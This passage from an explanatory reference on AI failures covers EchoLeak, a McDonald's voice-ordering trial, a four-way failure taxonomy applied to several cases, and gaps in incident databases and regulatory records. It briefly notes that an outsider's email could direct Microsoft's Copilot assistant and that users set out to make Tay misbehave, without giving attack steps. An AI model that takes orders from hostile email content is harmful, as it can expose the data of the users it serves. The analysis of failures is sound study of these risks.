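EchoLeak is strong evidence that the assumption was false in a widely sold product. The fix apparently closed this route, but others may exist. No theft is known to have occurred, so EchoLeak was in effect an experiment on a commercial system. It doesn't show how often criminals try the same attack.

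### Orders at a drive-through

Most failures do less harm, and nobody investigates them. The BBC reported in June 2024 that McDonald's was ending a trial of automated voice ordering at more than 100 American drive-throughs. Customers had posted videos of the system's mistakes. One woman said it had confused her order with someone else's and charged her for nine teas.

Background noise is a plausible cause of the errors in McDonald's drive-through orders. The microphone picks up engines, passengers and sometimes the next lane, so a system that works well on clear recordings could easily fail there. Unfamiliar accents or a fault in the ordering software could cause similar mistakes, and McDonald's did not publish a breakdown of the errors. An engineer could separate some of these causes by playing the same recorded orders to the system with and without background noise.

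### Sorting the failures

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji and colleagues argue that public debate about AI too often takes for granted that the products work. They sort failures into four groups:

- impossible tasks, which no system could do, either in principle or with any data that people could realistically collect
- engineering failures, which include bad design, faulty implementation and missing safety features
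- failures after deployment, when a system meets conditions it can't handle, comes under attack, or interacts with its surroundings in unexpected ways
- communication failures, in which a developer or seller overstates or misdescribes what the system can do

The classification fits these cases fairly well, though several belong in more than one group. The assignments below are this reference's own.

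| Case | Best fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Engineering: design, missing safety features | No goal for jaywalkers, and Volvo's braking switched off |
| Zillow | After deployment: new conditions | Prices moved more than the company had modelled as possible |
| Tay | After deployment: attack | Users set out to make it misbehave |
| Waymo, power failure | After deployment: unexpected interaction | Many cars asked the same staff for help at once |
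| Copilot | After deployment: vulnerable to attack | An outsider's email could direct the assistant |
| McDonald's | After deployment: new conditions | Noise is the likeliest cause, but nobody has confirmed it |

Zillow's failure might also belong among the impossible tasks. If nobody can forecast house prices to within 2 points six months ahead, better data would not have helped, and the company's mistake was to build a business that needed such forecasts. If the investors' allegations are true, the failure was also one of communication, because Zillow had credited its growing purchases to better pricing models and strong demand.

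The groups describe how a product failed but do not establish why. A false assumption about data could lead to an engineering failure in one product and a failure after deployment in another. The classification also has no obvious place for an operator looking at her phone. Using it to count causes would probably give too much weight to technology and too little to management.

### Where the counts come from

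The AI Incident Database collects public accounts of harm, or near harm, involving AI. Anyone can submit a news article or similar report, and editors decide whether to accept it and which incident it belongs to. For example, the database holds a copy of Microsoft's apology for Tay as report 2398 and groups it with other reports under incident 6. This grouping keeps a famous failure from counting as hundreds of incidents. Stanford University's AI Index used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024, up 56% from the year before. The count could have risen because AI became more dangerous, more people used it, or journalists wrote about it more.

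Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators to report certain vehicle crashes if an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not the press covered them. But NHTSA warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified, and that several companies may report the same crash. Some manufacturers' cars send crash data automatically, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains, so a company that detects more of its crashes can look more dangerous. NHTSA also changed the reporting rules in June 2025, which makes earlier and later totals hard to compare.

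These records contain only crashes, so they leave out a Waymo car that blocks a junction or passes a school bus without hitting anyone, even though both kinds of event have revealed faults in the system.

A manufacturer that finds a fault in a medical device usually starts the recall itself and notifies the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes it. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues matched recall records to the FDA's list of authorised devices that use AI. Manufacturers had recalled 60 (6%) of the 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, and about 43% of all recalls came within a year of authorisation.

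Lee and colleagues found that most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, meaning tests on patients or their data. Devices can be sold without it because most AI devices reach the American market through a route where the manufacturer must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, usually without a clinical trial. The finding fits the view that untested assumptions cause failures. The early timing of the recalls also supports this view, since a proper trial might have caught faults that appear within months.

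It still falls well short of proof. If 80% of all AI devices lacked clinical validation, then 80% of the recalled ones would lack it even if validation made no difference. A higher recall rate among unvalidated devices would be more persuasive, but companies that skip clinical validation may also be less careful in other ways. A recall may also have nothing to do with the device's AI, since a scanner that contains a learned model can have a loose part or an ordinary software bug. Someone would have to read the recall notices and trace each fault to its source before attributing any of the 109 errors to the data.

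### What the counts leave out

Databases that rely on news reports over-represent failures that make good stories. Suppose that in one year AI systems cause ten car crashes and 1,000 missed diagnoses. If journalists report nine of the crashes but only one in 100 of the missed diagnoses, the database will contain nine crashes and ten missed diagnoses. The two problems would look about equally common, even though missed diagnoses were 100 times as common as crashes. Missed diagnoses are especially easy to overlook because nobody may ever learn that the model was wrong.

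A count of failures also can't give a failure rate unless someone knows how much people use the systems. Nobody has a full list of the AI systems in use, let alone a record of how many decisions each one makes. Waymo is an exception because it publishes the distance its cars have driven without a human driver. A 2025 study by Waymo staff covered 56.7 million miles and estimated that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. Outsiders should check such a favourable estimate, but it is relevant to the school bus violations and the power failure because a system can have a serious, well-documented fault and still be safer overall than what it replaces.

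Even a complete record of failures would leave out the assumptions that turned out to be harmless. If a hundred systems all run on data that differ somewhat from their training data and two of them fail, investigators will find the mismatch in both and may well blame it. To judge whether the mismatch matters, they would also have to examine the 98 systems that didn't fail, which they have no reason to do.

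Hindsight adds to this problem. Once the cause of a failure is known, the assumption behind it looks careless, but before the San Francisco fire a reviewer at Waymo would have had to pick out a queue of confirmation requests from a long list of things that might go wrong. The fairest evidence of what designers should have known therefore comes from before the failure. Such evidence exists for Uber, whose operators trained on a closed course with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers.
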